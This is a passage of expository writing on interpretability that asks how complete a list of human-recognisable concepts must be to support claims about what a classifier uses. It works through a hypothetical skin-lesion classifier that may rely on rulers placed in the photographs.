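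A hospital might want to know whether a classifier of skin photographs relies on the rulers that doctors place beside suspicious moles. If a list of 24 concepts doesn't include rulers, but those concepts recover only half the classifier's accuracy, the list is weak evidence that the classifier doesn't use them.

There are also good reasons to accept an incomplete explanation. Vielhaben and colleagues themselves expect that networks don't rely entirely on human-like features. If so, a list limited to recognisable concepts may never be complete. A complete account could also be too long to use, since inneratom-ai's figure for one piece of text is about 286,000 neurons. Balasubramanian and Feizi's method lists only five concepts at a time, yet it identified the main topics of a text and steered the model better than SAEs did.

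The choice depends on what the analyst wants to claim. A removal experiment like Bau and colleagues' is enough to show that a classifier uses particular neurons to recognise ski resorts, whether or not the list of concepts is complete. Claiming that a classifier does not use rulers requires stronger evidence, but a direct test may still be better than a complete list. The hospital could edit rulers into and out of the photographs and see whether the predictions change.

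A total is harder to support than either claim, because reporting a total of 24 concepts implies that there isn't a twenty-fifth. An analyst without good evidence of completeness can still report that people recognised at least 24.
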